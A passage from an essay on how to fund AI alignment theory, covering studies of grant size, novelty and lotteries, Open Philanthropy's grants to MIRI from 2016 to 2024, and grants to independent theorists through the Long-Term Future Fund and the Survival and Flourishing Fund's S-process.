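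The evidence that reviewers penalise novelty is weaker. Boudreau and his co-authors measured novelty by the share of a proposal's pairs of subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After they adjusted for the applicant's record, the topic and the proposal's format, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. But they could make these adjustments for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, and without them the gap was a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. The experiment measured reviewers' opinions and not the projects' results, so it can't show whether reviewers were prejudiced against new ideas or had good reason to doubt them.

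Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied how novel papers fared after publication. They checked whether each of 661,643 papers from 2001, across all fields, cited any two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. Such a new pair suggests that the paper combines ideas from separate areas. About 89% of papers had none. They counted a paper as highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field for the number of new pairs, with extra weight for pairs of journals that had little in common, and they followed its citations for 15 years.

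| Outcome for highly novel papers | Odds, compared with papers that had no new pair |
|---|---|
| Among the most-cited 1% | 57% higher |
| Among the most-cited 10%, rather than the middle 80% | 18% higher |
| Among the least-cited 10%, rather than the middle 80% | 15% higher |
| Among the most-cited 1%, counting only citations from other fields | 95% higher |
| Among the most-cited 1%, counting only citations from their own field | No clear difference |

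Novel research produces more big successes and more failures, as hits-based giving assumes, but the increase in big successes is small in absolute terms. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the most-cited 1%, a highly novel paper has a chance of about 1.6%. Somebody who funded only highly novel papers would still miss more than 98 times in 100, so novelty alone is a poor reason to fund a project.

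Highly novel papers were also slow to gain recognition. In their first two years they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited, and their advantage appeared only in the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took nine years to show an advantage. According to *Triadic Novelty* (2025), papers that introduced new topics had no significant citation advantage after five years, and benefited only when other researchers took up the topic. These studies leave out projects that never led to a paper. The main measure used by Wang and his co-authors also counted a new pair of journals only if somebody used it again within three years, which excludes some dead ends.

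The most useful result for a funder of alignment theory is that novel papers did best in other fields and had no clear advantage in their own. If researchers in information theory or machine learning start using natural latents, that is probably a better sign than enthusiasm among the handful of people who already work on them.

### Many small grants or a few large ones

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They modelled a researcher's scientific impact as

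I = aF^b

where F is the researcher's funding and a and b are constants. If b is below 1, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, and a funder gets more from many small grants than from a few large ones.

For the number of papers, b was about 0.4 in ecology and animal biology and 0.84 in chemistry. At ecology's b of 0.39, doubling a researcher's grant would yield 31% more papers, whereas giving the same money to a second, similar researcher would yield 100% more. For total citations, b ranged from 0.73 to 1.14 and was never clearly different from 1, so returns on that measure may hardly have diminished.

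Funders of alignment research have mostly assumed steeper diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling spending produces 1.23 times as much progress, and Karnofsky's rule is that ten times the money does twice the good. Both correspond to a b of 0.3. The Canadian figures describe individual researchers, not whole fields, so they don't refute these guesses. The figures also probably overstate the effect of money, since better researchers tend to win bigger grants.

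Spreading money across researchers worked better even when the awas a single outstanding paper. Fortin and Currie compared one researcher with a random pair who each had half as much funding. On average, the better-funded researcher's best paper had 14% fewer citations than the pair's best paper. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation in impact, so the chance that a second researcher would be much better was worth more than a bigger budget for the first.

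A much larger study from Japan supports the same conclusion. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) examined 182,810 grants in biology and medicine and counted how often the grantees' papers carried keywords that were spreading quickly through the literature at the time. Researchers with larger grants generally produced more of these keywords, but grants under 5 million yen a year (roughly $45,000) produced the most per yen.

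Both studies have a flaw that favours small grants. They credit a grant with everything the researcher published over a period, no matter who paid for it. If a laboratory gets 2 million yen from one funder and 50 million from others, all of its work is credited to the small grant. The grants also did not pay the researchers' own salaries. A theory grant often covers little besides salary, so splitting $200,000 in two might fund two half-time theorists.

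The lesson for theory is therefore to fund more people rather than make grants smaller. Five independent theorists are probably a better bet than one theorist with four assistants, which fits Soares's claim that alignment researchers don't stack. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review from January 2025, collects the arguments for concentrating funding, such as that past performance predicts future performance and that some science needs telescopes or particle accelerators that no small grant could buy. The equipment argument doesn't apply to theorists, but they do need colleagues. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that research groups generally seem to need about five to eight members, and finds no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. Those figures come from established sciences, but they are a reason to bring scattered theorists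 together, even if each has a separate agenda.

### Drawing lots

Funders who spread money more widely still have to choose among proposals, and reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. An independent report for the UK government measured the consistency of average review scores, where 1 means perfect agreement, at 0.4 for three reviewers and 0.7 for nine. If reviewers' errors are independent, those figures imply a consistency of only about 0.2 between any two individual reviewers. Nine reviewers for a proposal on natural latents would be nearly everyone who works on the subject full time, and many of them would be the applicant's collaborators or rivals.

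Some funders check that proposals are good enough and then choose among them by lottery. *Nature* described a new wave of such schemes in *When the best decision is no decision* (2026). The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for its small research grants since 2022. Applications have risen from about 600 a round to over 1,100, and around 60% pass the quality check. In a paper on how the lottery changed who applies, Thomas, Barnett and Emond found that the rise was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian applicants. These results don't show whether the research is any better.

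A lottery would take less of a theory funder's limited attention than ranking proposals, and it would sacrifice little if the funder couldn't rank them anyway. It would also create a fair comparison group of people who passed the check but lost the draw, which the HHMI study lacked. But the field is too small for this comparison to be useful. To tell a 10% success rate from a 5% one by conventional statistical standards, a funder would need over 400 people in each group.

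The opposite approach is to let one enthusiastic reviewer champion a proposal over the others' objections. This is much closer to Karnofsky's ideal grant, and it could change many decisions. In the medical school experiment, ranking each proposal by its closest expert's score moved proposals by an average of 32 places out of 150. There seems to be little evidence on whether champions pick better projects.

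### Successes chosen afterwards

Karnofsky's case for long shots relies more on historical gambles that succeeded by their donors' standards than on studies like these. The Rockefeller Foundation began funding crop research in Mexico in 1943, and the resulting wheat helped start the Green Revolution. Katharine McCormick, an heiress, paid for most of the research behind the contraceptive pill. Several conservative foundations spent decades supporting legal scholars and student groups in the United States, and some of the groups' members later became judges.

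A list of successful long shots leaves out the number of attempts, so it can't show the hit rate. Suppose that ten long shots each did $1 billion of good and that every long shot cost $2 million. The same list of ten successes could reflect a return of $50 of good per dollar if philanthropists made 100 such grants, or 50 cents per dollar if they made 10,000.

Karnofsky judged the ordinary rules of careful giving by whether they would have discouraged the biggest successes. His test has the same problem, because it doesn't count the failures a rule screens out. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposals would be hits, and a rule that demands strong evidence rejects eight of them. The rule fails his test badly. But if it also rejects 950 of the 990 failures, two of the remaining 42 proposals are hits, and the hit rate rises from 1% to nearly 5%. A funder who can afford only 42 grants should keep the rule.

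Karnofsky looked through a casebook of 100 philanthropic projects. *hits-based giving project*, by a researcher writing as riceissa, quotes his finding that 9 of the 14 most impressive cases dated from before 1950, although 78 of the 100 were more recent. So about two in five of the older cases impressed him, against one in sixteen of the newer ones. Early philanthropists may have had easier opportunities, or people may have forgotten all but the best of the old projects. Somebody had already chosen which projects went into the book, so 14 in 100 is not a hit rate.

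In December 2016 Peter Wildeford offered $1,500 to anyone who would measure the hit rate properly. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* he suggested adding up the good done by the biggest hits of the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000, then dividing it by everything those foundations had spent. By March 2017 he had a volunteer, a budget of $2,000 and a narrower design, in which judges would compare 40 grants without knowing which half came from funders that took risks and which from funders that preferred proven programmes. This design would not have produced a hit rate either, because the volunteer was supposed to pick, from each funder, two grants that looked especially successful and two that looked average.

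The project ended that August for lack of data. Most large foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that existed typically began after 2000. The Hewlett Foundation dates from 1966, but riceissa found that its database went back only to 2000. Older grants might also have been the wrong ones to count, because the notes suggest that foundations may not have practised hits-based giving before the 1990s. The notes quote an estimate by Waldemar Nielsen, a historian of the big foundations, that only about 10% of the Ford Foundation's spending was experimental or activist, and that the share at most other large foundations was closer to 1%.

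### Fields that could recognise success

Even the donors in Karnofsky's examples could find out whether their money was working. Wheat breeders could weigh each harvest. Clinical trials could show whether a pill prevented pregnancy, and American regulators approved it in 1960, seven years after McCormick began paying. The legal movement is the closest of the three to alignment theory, because its donors supported unfashionable scholars for years with little to measure. But the movement was trying to win people over, so its donors could eventually count the professors and judges who had joined it. Counting supporters wouldn't show whether an alignment theory is correct, because a theory could persuade everyone in the field and still be wrong.

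Biologists also had experiments and journals. Other laboratories could try Capecchi's method, and HHMI's reviewers could judge an investigator largely from five papers. Much of alignment theory appears on web forums, and a proof is only a partial substitute for an experiment.

The success rates in these studies don't carry over to alignment theory. One paper in a hundred reaches the most-cited 1% by definition, even in a bad year, but nothing guarantees that one theory of agency in a hundred, or any at all, will work. Citations would also arrive too late to help. If the mean time to advanced AI is five years, the deadline formula gives only a 5% chance that it is at least 15 years away, which is the period over which Wang and his co-authors counted citations.

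The findings about people carry over better. Reviewers of abstract theory probably disagree at least as much as reviewers of medical research, and a theorist who could lose her income in two years has the same reason to play safe as a biologist. That favours long grants with a guaranteed wind-down, at least for theorists with a strong record. But HHMI's investigators needed four or five years to pull ahead, and on the same five-year assumption there is about a 60% chance that AI will have arrived by then. A funder who expects AI that soon needs earlier evidence of whether the theory is any good. Open Philanthropy sought such evidence when it asked outside academics to review MIRI's papers.

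## How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's agent foundations research, 2016 to 2024

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the institute's research. It explained the grant at unusual length because it had found MIRI's work hard to assess and expected other donors to want a frank opinion. Over the next four years, it gave MIRI about $14 million more, with much less explanation.

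MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mostly publicised the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, mainly agent foundations. By 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year. It worked outside academia and much of its work did not fit any established subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to judge its research.

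### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked for MIRI's best work from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent four papers and one unpublished result. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute and to avoid older papers on which one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have collaborated.

Four of the five results dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. A sensible person would say there is a one in ten chance that it is 7, but standard probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1, because the digit is already fixed. The fifth was about computer systems that reason about systems like themselves. A program might try to prove that its next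 version is safe before installing it, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems make such proofs difficult.

Open Philanthropy put a great deal of work into its review for a grant of $500,000. Two of its four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each paper. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI wanted to keep the unpublished result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda might make AI safer. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to discuss it all.

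All four advisers had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as MIRI (2016) noted when it announced the grant. The paper set out a research agenda much closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's. The advisers were therefore judging a rival approach, though that doesn't make them wrong about MIRI.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It was especially tentative about the agenda's potential, because some advisers thought a version of it could be valuable if done well. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was particularly unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

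They compared the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would do substantially better. The comparison is a little unfair to MIRI as a whole because the sample favoured newer staff, but MIRI had chosen these results as among its best.

The paper on self-reasoning did best. It described a theorem prover programmed to handle proofs about programs that check proofs about other such programs, to any chosen depth. According to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. One of the foundation's advisers thought it seemed the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but still rated it less promising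 than usual for safety. The adviser expected advanced AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb, using logic only when useful.

*Inductive Coherence*, one of the papers on logical uncertainty, fared worse. It describes an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements eventually satisfy certain consistency rules. An outside reviewer objected that the running time grows doubly exponentially, and that a user who has to act early has no guarantee that the probabilities are any good yet. The reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted to not having read the papers very carefully. I think the most telling criticism came from one of the advisers, who argued that a system can miss some patterns and still be safe if it knows how uncertain it is, but that a system satisfying the paper's rules could still be confidently wrong when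 it matters.

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied on its behalf in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He agreed that real AI systems would rely on rules of thumb, but argued that these rules approximate some ideal way of reasoning, and that if the ideal would fail, the approximation probably will too. He also said that MIRI wanted to know what good reasoning would be even with unlimited computing power, and wasn't looking for practical algorithms yet.

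Soares traced most of the disagreement to two of his own beliefs. He thought it would be much harder to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI came first. The second belief now looks weaker, because today's leading systems all come from deep learning. It is still unclear whether anyone can make those systems safe without the understanding he wanted.

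### A prediction that reviewers would be unimpressed

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them. For *Inductive Coherence* he gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would find it "meh", with 20% each for "good" and "bad". He gave the paper on self-reasoning a 10% chance of "good", and a related paper on online learning an 8% chance. He said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

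He was right about the general tone, but he underestimated the paper on self-reasoning. One reviewer also said the main proof in the online learning paper had too many gaps for anyone to establish whether the paper's results were valid, but suspected that the authors could fix the proof. MIRI then posted clarifications.

MIRI had also warned Open Philanthropy that, even if MIRI had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for. The warning was convenient for MIRI, but there were plausible reasons for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the ideas that eventually work in a safe AI to have very simple cores, so that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought a difficult proof was usually a sign that MIRI was still confused. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the online learning paper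 was compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method for respecting logical relationships between statements, and the online learning paper gave a method for learning from patterns in which statements turn out true. For Soares, the interesting discovery was that the simple versions of the two methods didn't fit together. MIRI's attempts to combine them had led to the unpublished result, which a reviewer who saw only one paper could hardly have guessed.

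If MIRI was right about this, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from an unimpressed reviewer. Suppose a funder thinks an agenda has a 20% chance of being valuable, and expects a reviewer to be unimpressed 80% of the time if it is valuable and 95% of the time if it isn't. One unimpressed review would then lower the funder's estimate only to about 17%.

A bad research agenda could come with the same warning. Dewey's view is harder to dismiss than the outside reviews because he had many conversations with MIRI's staff, and Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced after trying hard to understand the case. MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable, but it was more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction.

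### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. It thought it could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and gave several reasons for choosing $500,000.

Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own judgement. MIRI had worked on the problem for many years when few others did, and Christiano, who had thought about it longest of the advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better, but he might also have spent so long on it because he already found this kind of research promising. Uncertainty makes it worth keeping a team together until better evidence arrives, though it doesn't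 by itself raise a grant's expected value. Open Philanthropy planned to do roughly that, expecting to renew the grant after a year but to stop within two or three years if it saw no stronger case for the research.

MIRI also had few other potential funders, since traditional funders were less likely to pay for its work than for most research that Open Philanthropy could support. The grant could therefore make a large difference if the agenda was better than it looked.

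Open Philanthropy separately valued the diversity of views that MIRI brought to the field. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about ordinary approaches to safety, and Open Philanthropy thought that some people should concentrate on how those approaches might go wrong. It also expected MIRI to attract new researchers without taking many from the leading AI laboratories, where it guessed those researchers would do more good.

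The rest was largely credit for past work. MIRI had written in depth about how to give AI the right values as early as 2001, and had helped start or support other organisations that Open Philanthropy valued. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should receive something for this. Open Philanthropy also counted part of the money as payment for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

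MIRI's past work is a weak reason to fund agent foundations, because most of the listed achievements came from writing and organising. They suggest that MIRI might do more good through writing and organising, but not that its theorems would matter. The diversity argument would also support funding any other group of thoughtful pessimists. Only Open Philanthropy's uncertainty and the lack of other funders directly concern the research agenda, so the grant shows much less confidence in theory than its size might suggest.

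Open Philanthropy also chose the size of the grant partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it. The amount, $500,000, was close to what it expected to give its better academic grantees. Sending this signal was sensible if other donors would copy a large foundation, but it meant that the amount wasn't based only on what MIRI could do with additional money.

Open Philanthropy also saw reasons to give MIRI nothing. It thought that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and it worried that MIRI's staff had very little experience with machine learning.

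### One enthusiastic reviewer

Just over a year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had turned down in 2016.

The main reason was a very positive review of the previously confidential result, which MIRI had by then published. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors describe an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and improves these probabilities over time, often predicting which statements are true long before it could check them. They treat the probabilities as market prices and require, roughly, that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limit on losses can make unlimited profits.

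The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's research. It said that it wouldn't usually make such a large grant for this reason alone, and it was still sceptical given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now had a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

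With the illustrative numbers above, one enthusiastic review raises the funder's estimate from 20% to 50%. That increase is right only if the funder asked one person. If nine other independent reviewers had read the same work and found it unimpressive, the estimate would end at about 18%. Open Philanthropy's position was between these two cases. Most of the 2016 reviewers had never seen logical induction, so their low opinions of other papers were weak evidence about it. But Open Philanthropy had already looked for an enthusiast like this and failed to find one.

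The review was also better evidence about MIRI's researchers than about their agenda. A strong theorem shows that the people who proved it are capable, which matters to a funder that had compared their earlier output to a student's. But the theorem doesn't address the objection that advanced AI will not reason the way it describes.

### Two grants set by averaging

Open Philanthropy made two more grants for MIRI's general support, and a committee decided the size of both.

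| Date | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff judgement after the review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff judgement, largely because of one strong review |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of committee members' votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of committee members' votes |

The 2019 figure includes money added that November. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 in 2018 to help technically skilled people retrain for alignment research.

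The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. As Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains, members read materials from several organisations, discussed them, and then each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. They could also vote to save some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals instead of seeking a majority or a consensus, to leave room for individual judgement.

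Averaging the members' proposed grants is fairly favorable to long shots. If four of five members would give a theory group nothing and the fifth would give it $5 million, the group gets $1 million, whereas a majority vote would give it nothing. Averaging is a reasonable way to fund an agenda that a few well-informed people believe in and most do not, and it takes much less work than the 2016 review.

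However, when a committee sets the amount, no single person has to defend it. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says only that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the figure. Open Philanthropy gave the same short explanation in 2020 for a grant 15 times as large as its first to MIRI. About 70% of its general support for MIRI therefore came with almost no new public reasoning. Open Philanthropy admitted that it was struggling to understand its largest grantees in this area well enough to oversee them, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had gone deeper than they had. It ended the committee in February 2022 and passed the work to specialised teams.

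### What the larger grants paid for

In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research, which Soares later described as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align without relying on methods like deep learning. The work involved building software as well as proving theorems, and MIRI kept it secret by default. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) put its spending at just over $3.75 million in 2018, up from a budget of $2.1 million in 2017. MIRI (2019) expected to spend about $6 million in 2019, and its spending in 2020 passed $7.4 million. Open Philanthropy had aimed in 2017 to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and by 2020 MIRI expected the foundation's grants to cover roughly 60%.

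Agent foundations was still a priority in 2018, but according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the new research had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. MIRI ranked its programmes without saying how much it spent on each. If agent foundations received a third of the money, which is only a guess, the two grants set by the committee paid for about $3.5 million of agent foundations research. Much of the money from Open Philanthropy's largest grants therefore went to research that none of its 2016 reviewers had read.

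Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations work, publicly predicted how much progress it would make in 2018 in each of five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. By his own scoring, the published results fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. MIRI warned that the scores were a poor guide to its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than he expected. Karnofsky wanted forecasts like these from his own staff, but MIRI stopped making them after one year because it couldn't tell what it would publish in 2019 and what it would keep private.

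In December 2020, the year of its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, MIRI announced that the research it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep focusing on it. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. He stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought remained.

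The grant was for general support, so MIRI was free to drop the project and try something else, which makes the failure look less bad for the funder. Staged grants rely on a funder to recognise failure, but here the people who had believed in the research most, and knew it best, recognised the failure themselves and said so publicly. A grant restricted to the new research would have given them a reason to keep going.

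### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI continued its agent foundations research after the 2020 announcement. The public work it found most interesting that year was two new mathematical frameworks, one of them for modelling agents. But its leaders kept losing hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. In April 2024, Harlan Stewart reported in MIRI's newsletter that the organisation's new top priority was public communication and policy, aimed at an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

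The agent foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results within the relevant timeframes. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or letting it run independently under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided it was best to separate.

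Money was probably not the main problem, because MIRI was hiring for its communications and policy teams at the time. One staff member, who thought it was good that agent foundations research existed, said the leaders didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves.

Another commenter reasonably asked why MIRI would campaign for a pause without funding the research that a pause would allow time for. MIRI's choice was consistent, though, because its leaders doubted that the research could produce much in time without a pause.

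MIRI's leaders eventually stopped supporting the research that Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted, but they did so for different reasons, so their decision does not show that the advisers had been right all along. The advisers mostly thought that advanced AI would not need the theory. MIRI's leaders still thought the problem was extremely hard, and gave up on the theory because it was too slow. The advisers' warning about deep learning within 20 years looks prescient after only ten, though they were describing a possible scenario rather than predicting it.

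The outcome is also weak evidence about whether the original grant was a good bet, since even a long shot worth funding will usually fail. No one knows what the four to six extra researchers of 2016 would have found, because when MIRI did get the money to grow, it spent much of it on other work. One organisation's history can show weaknesses in how a funder makes decisions, such as relying on a single review or giving the least explanation for its largest grants, but it isn't enough to estimate how often theoretical research succeeds.

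### The theorists after MIRI

The team's members set out to continue as independent researchers. One of them, Abram Demski, had been without a job for a little over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in 2024. Deciding the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs had then taken more. He had not yet secured any funding, so he invited readers to support him through Patreon, a website for regular small payments. His highest tier was at first $50 a month, so he would have needed about 333 supporters at that tier to earn $200,000 a year before fees.

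Demski planned to continue his work on agent foundations, particularly on when an AI that can modify itself will preserve its own safety, but he wanted to do it openly. He thought that secrecy at MIRI had slowed research significantly by cutting off feedback, although some of his colleagues had disagreed. It had also never been clear to him how a secret discovery would help anyone.

A commenter on MIRI's announcement at first thought the split was a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team, he decided they would be better off in their own organisation than in one whose leaders had lost hope in their work. He was helping them look for a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that could receive donations for them, and expected this to work for most of them.

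Now that the theorists work independently, a donor can pay for agent foundations without the money going to other programmes, as happened at MIRI. But the theorists no longer have an organisation to raise money for them, so each has to persuade funders separately. A funder who examined each of them as thoroughly as Open Philanthropy examined MIRI in 2016 could easily spend more on the reviews than on the research.

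## What the grant records show: theory compared with empirical work

John Wentworth is a theorist without an employer who has worked on abstraction with grant money since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 in 2019 and $35,000 in 2021. Grant listings also show $180,000 from the same fund in 2022 and $200,000 in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 in 2025. These grants total $703,000, less than a tenth of what MIRI spent in 2020 alone.

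### Why the Long-Term Future Fund backed Wentworth

Habryka (2019), one of the fund's managers, explained the first grant in two sentences. MIRI's researchers liked the research directions Wentworth had suggested at a MIRI summer programme. Other alignment researchers vouched for him, and several leading ones had responded well to his online posts. Habryka didn't estimate the chance that a theory of abstraction would work. The stated purpose was to build the theory by studying real-world systems to get fast feedback, so Wentworth was already promising what critics say theory lacks.

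The second grant paid for tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, and the fund's managers were unusually keen on it. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), four of the six gave it the highest score, one scored it lower and one didn't score it. The manager who wrote it up thought understanding abstraction would help people see how AI models work internally. He also cared whether ordinary training might produce an aligned AI by default, though he didn't expect Wentworth's analysis to change his view much.

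He would have supported the grant even without liking the project. He wrote that researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" so that they feel free to pursue things others don't find exciting. The Howard Hughes appointments in biology are based on the same reasoning, but $35,000 is very little money for this purpose.

Both decisions relied on people close to MIRI. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, then on its agent foundations team, were very positive about Wentworth, and the manager considered MIRI's researchers good judges of work in their field. It is hard to see who else he could have asked, but other reviewers might have judged Wentworth differently. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers thought much less of MIRI's papers than MIRI did.

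### Other theorists on the fund's list

Habryka's 2019 round also gave $30,000 to Daniel Demski for agent foundations. Demski wanted to show, from weaker assumptions than usual, that an agent with sensible preferences must act as if it had probabilities and utilities. The published case for this grant also consisted mostly of testimonials.

Alexander Turner received three grants of $30,000 between 2019 and 2021. He was trying to formalise side effects so that a designer could penalise an AI for causing them. Habryka thought this very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment, and wrote in 2019 that he was endorsing how Turner worked, not the research direction. He said he would probably have turned Turner down without endorsements from researchers he trusted. By 2020 he had become more open to the approach. He had also come to think that a promising approach many people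 doubt is generally better to pursue than one already known to be good, because somebody else is less likely to pursue it. That is a fair point, but funders can't use it to identify which of the doubted approaches are promising.

Adam Gleave, another manager, was warier of long-term independent research and set a fairly high bar for it, because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. Adam Shimi, who wanted to formalise what it means for a system to have goals, still got $60,000. He had a doctorate in theoretical computer science, spent an hour a week with a researcher at MIRI, and was looking for a job at an organisation. Gleave's bar would be awkward for most theorists outside universities, because they normally work alone.

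*July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports another grant of this kind, $80,000 to Alex Flint for work on optimisation, knowledge and agency. Habryka valued Flint's ability to expose hidden assumptions in how researchers pose problems. He hoped this would keep the field from replacing its hard problems with easier ones that earn prestige faster, a practice Wentworth later called streetlighting.

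In the same report, Gleave renewed support for Joe Collman, who studies how people might supervise an AI by having AIs debate each other. Collman had produced little tangible output from two earlier grants. Gleave gave him the benefit of the doubt because the problems were inherently risky, but said he would give more weight to concrete output next time. Staged funding works roughly this way in practice, with a lenient first test and a warning that the next will be stricter.

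Grants to Wentworth, Demski, Turner, Shimi and Flint, the only ones counted here as theory, made up 13% of the fund's money in the 2019 round and 8% in each of the May and July 2021 rounds. The rounds also funded work on pandemics, forecasting and nuclear war, so theory's share of the AI grants was higher. The theory grants were still small. In the May 2021 round, one doctoral student interested in making machine learning more robust received $250,000, twice as much as Wentworth, Turner and Shimi combined.

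These reports are unusually candid, but they don't cover everything. From July 2021 the fund let grantees opt out of public reports. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) say in *December 2021* that two of 34 grantees opted out, and that the fund referred two more grants, worth $110,000, to private donors. That $110,000 is small beside the $2.1 million the fund paid out in that period, but it could still matter for a subject as small as abstraction research, since it is more than Wentworth's first two grants together.

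### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method called the S-process, short for simulation process. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve evaluators, known as recommenders, advised Jaan Tallinn on his 2025 grants.

1. An applicant asks for a speculation grant, a quick advance. If the fund approves one, the recommenders are free to evaluate the application.
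2. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how much good each further dollar would do. In practice this means choosing the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which money would be useless, and how fast the value falls in between.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
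5. Software uses all the curves to simulate who would fund what under many different ways of delegating the money.
6. Tallinn adjusts the results and settles the amounts.

A simplified case shows why this suits long shots. Suppose a donor lets Ana and Ben direct $200,000 each, in small alternating steps. Ana values the first dollar for a theory group at 10 and the first dollar for a laboratory at 5. Ben values them at 0 and 8. Each value falls linearly, reaching zero once the group in question has $300,000. Ben gives all his money to the laboratory. Ana gives all of hers to the theory group, because she values even her last dollar there at 3.3. By then the laboratory has Ben's $200,000, and she values another dollar for it at only 1.7. The theory group ends up with half the money although Ben thinks it worthless, whereas it would get nothing if every grant needed approval from both of them.

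One enthusiast can therefore get a proposal funded, and the fund says it designed the system to allow this. It warns readers not to take the results as the group's average opinion. But the enthusiast can only spend what the donor entrusts to her. If the donor had given Ana $20,000, the theory group could not have received more than that. She also has to prefer theory to everything else that still needs funding, and colleagues may change her mind during the discussions.

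In 2025 the fund added a simulated thirteenth recommender, whose curves averaged those of the other recommenders. This gave some money to proposals that had broad support but weren't at the top of anyone's list.

### Theory in the 2025 round

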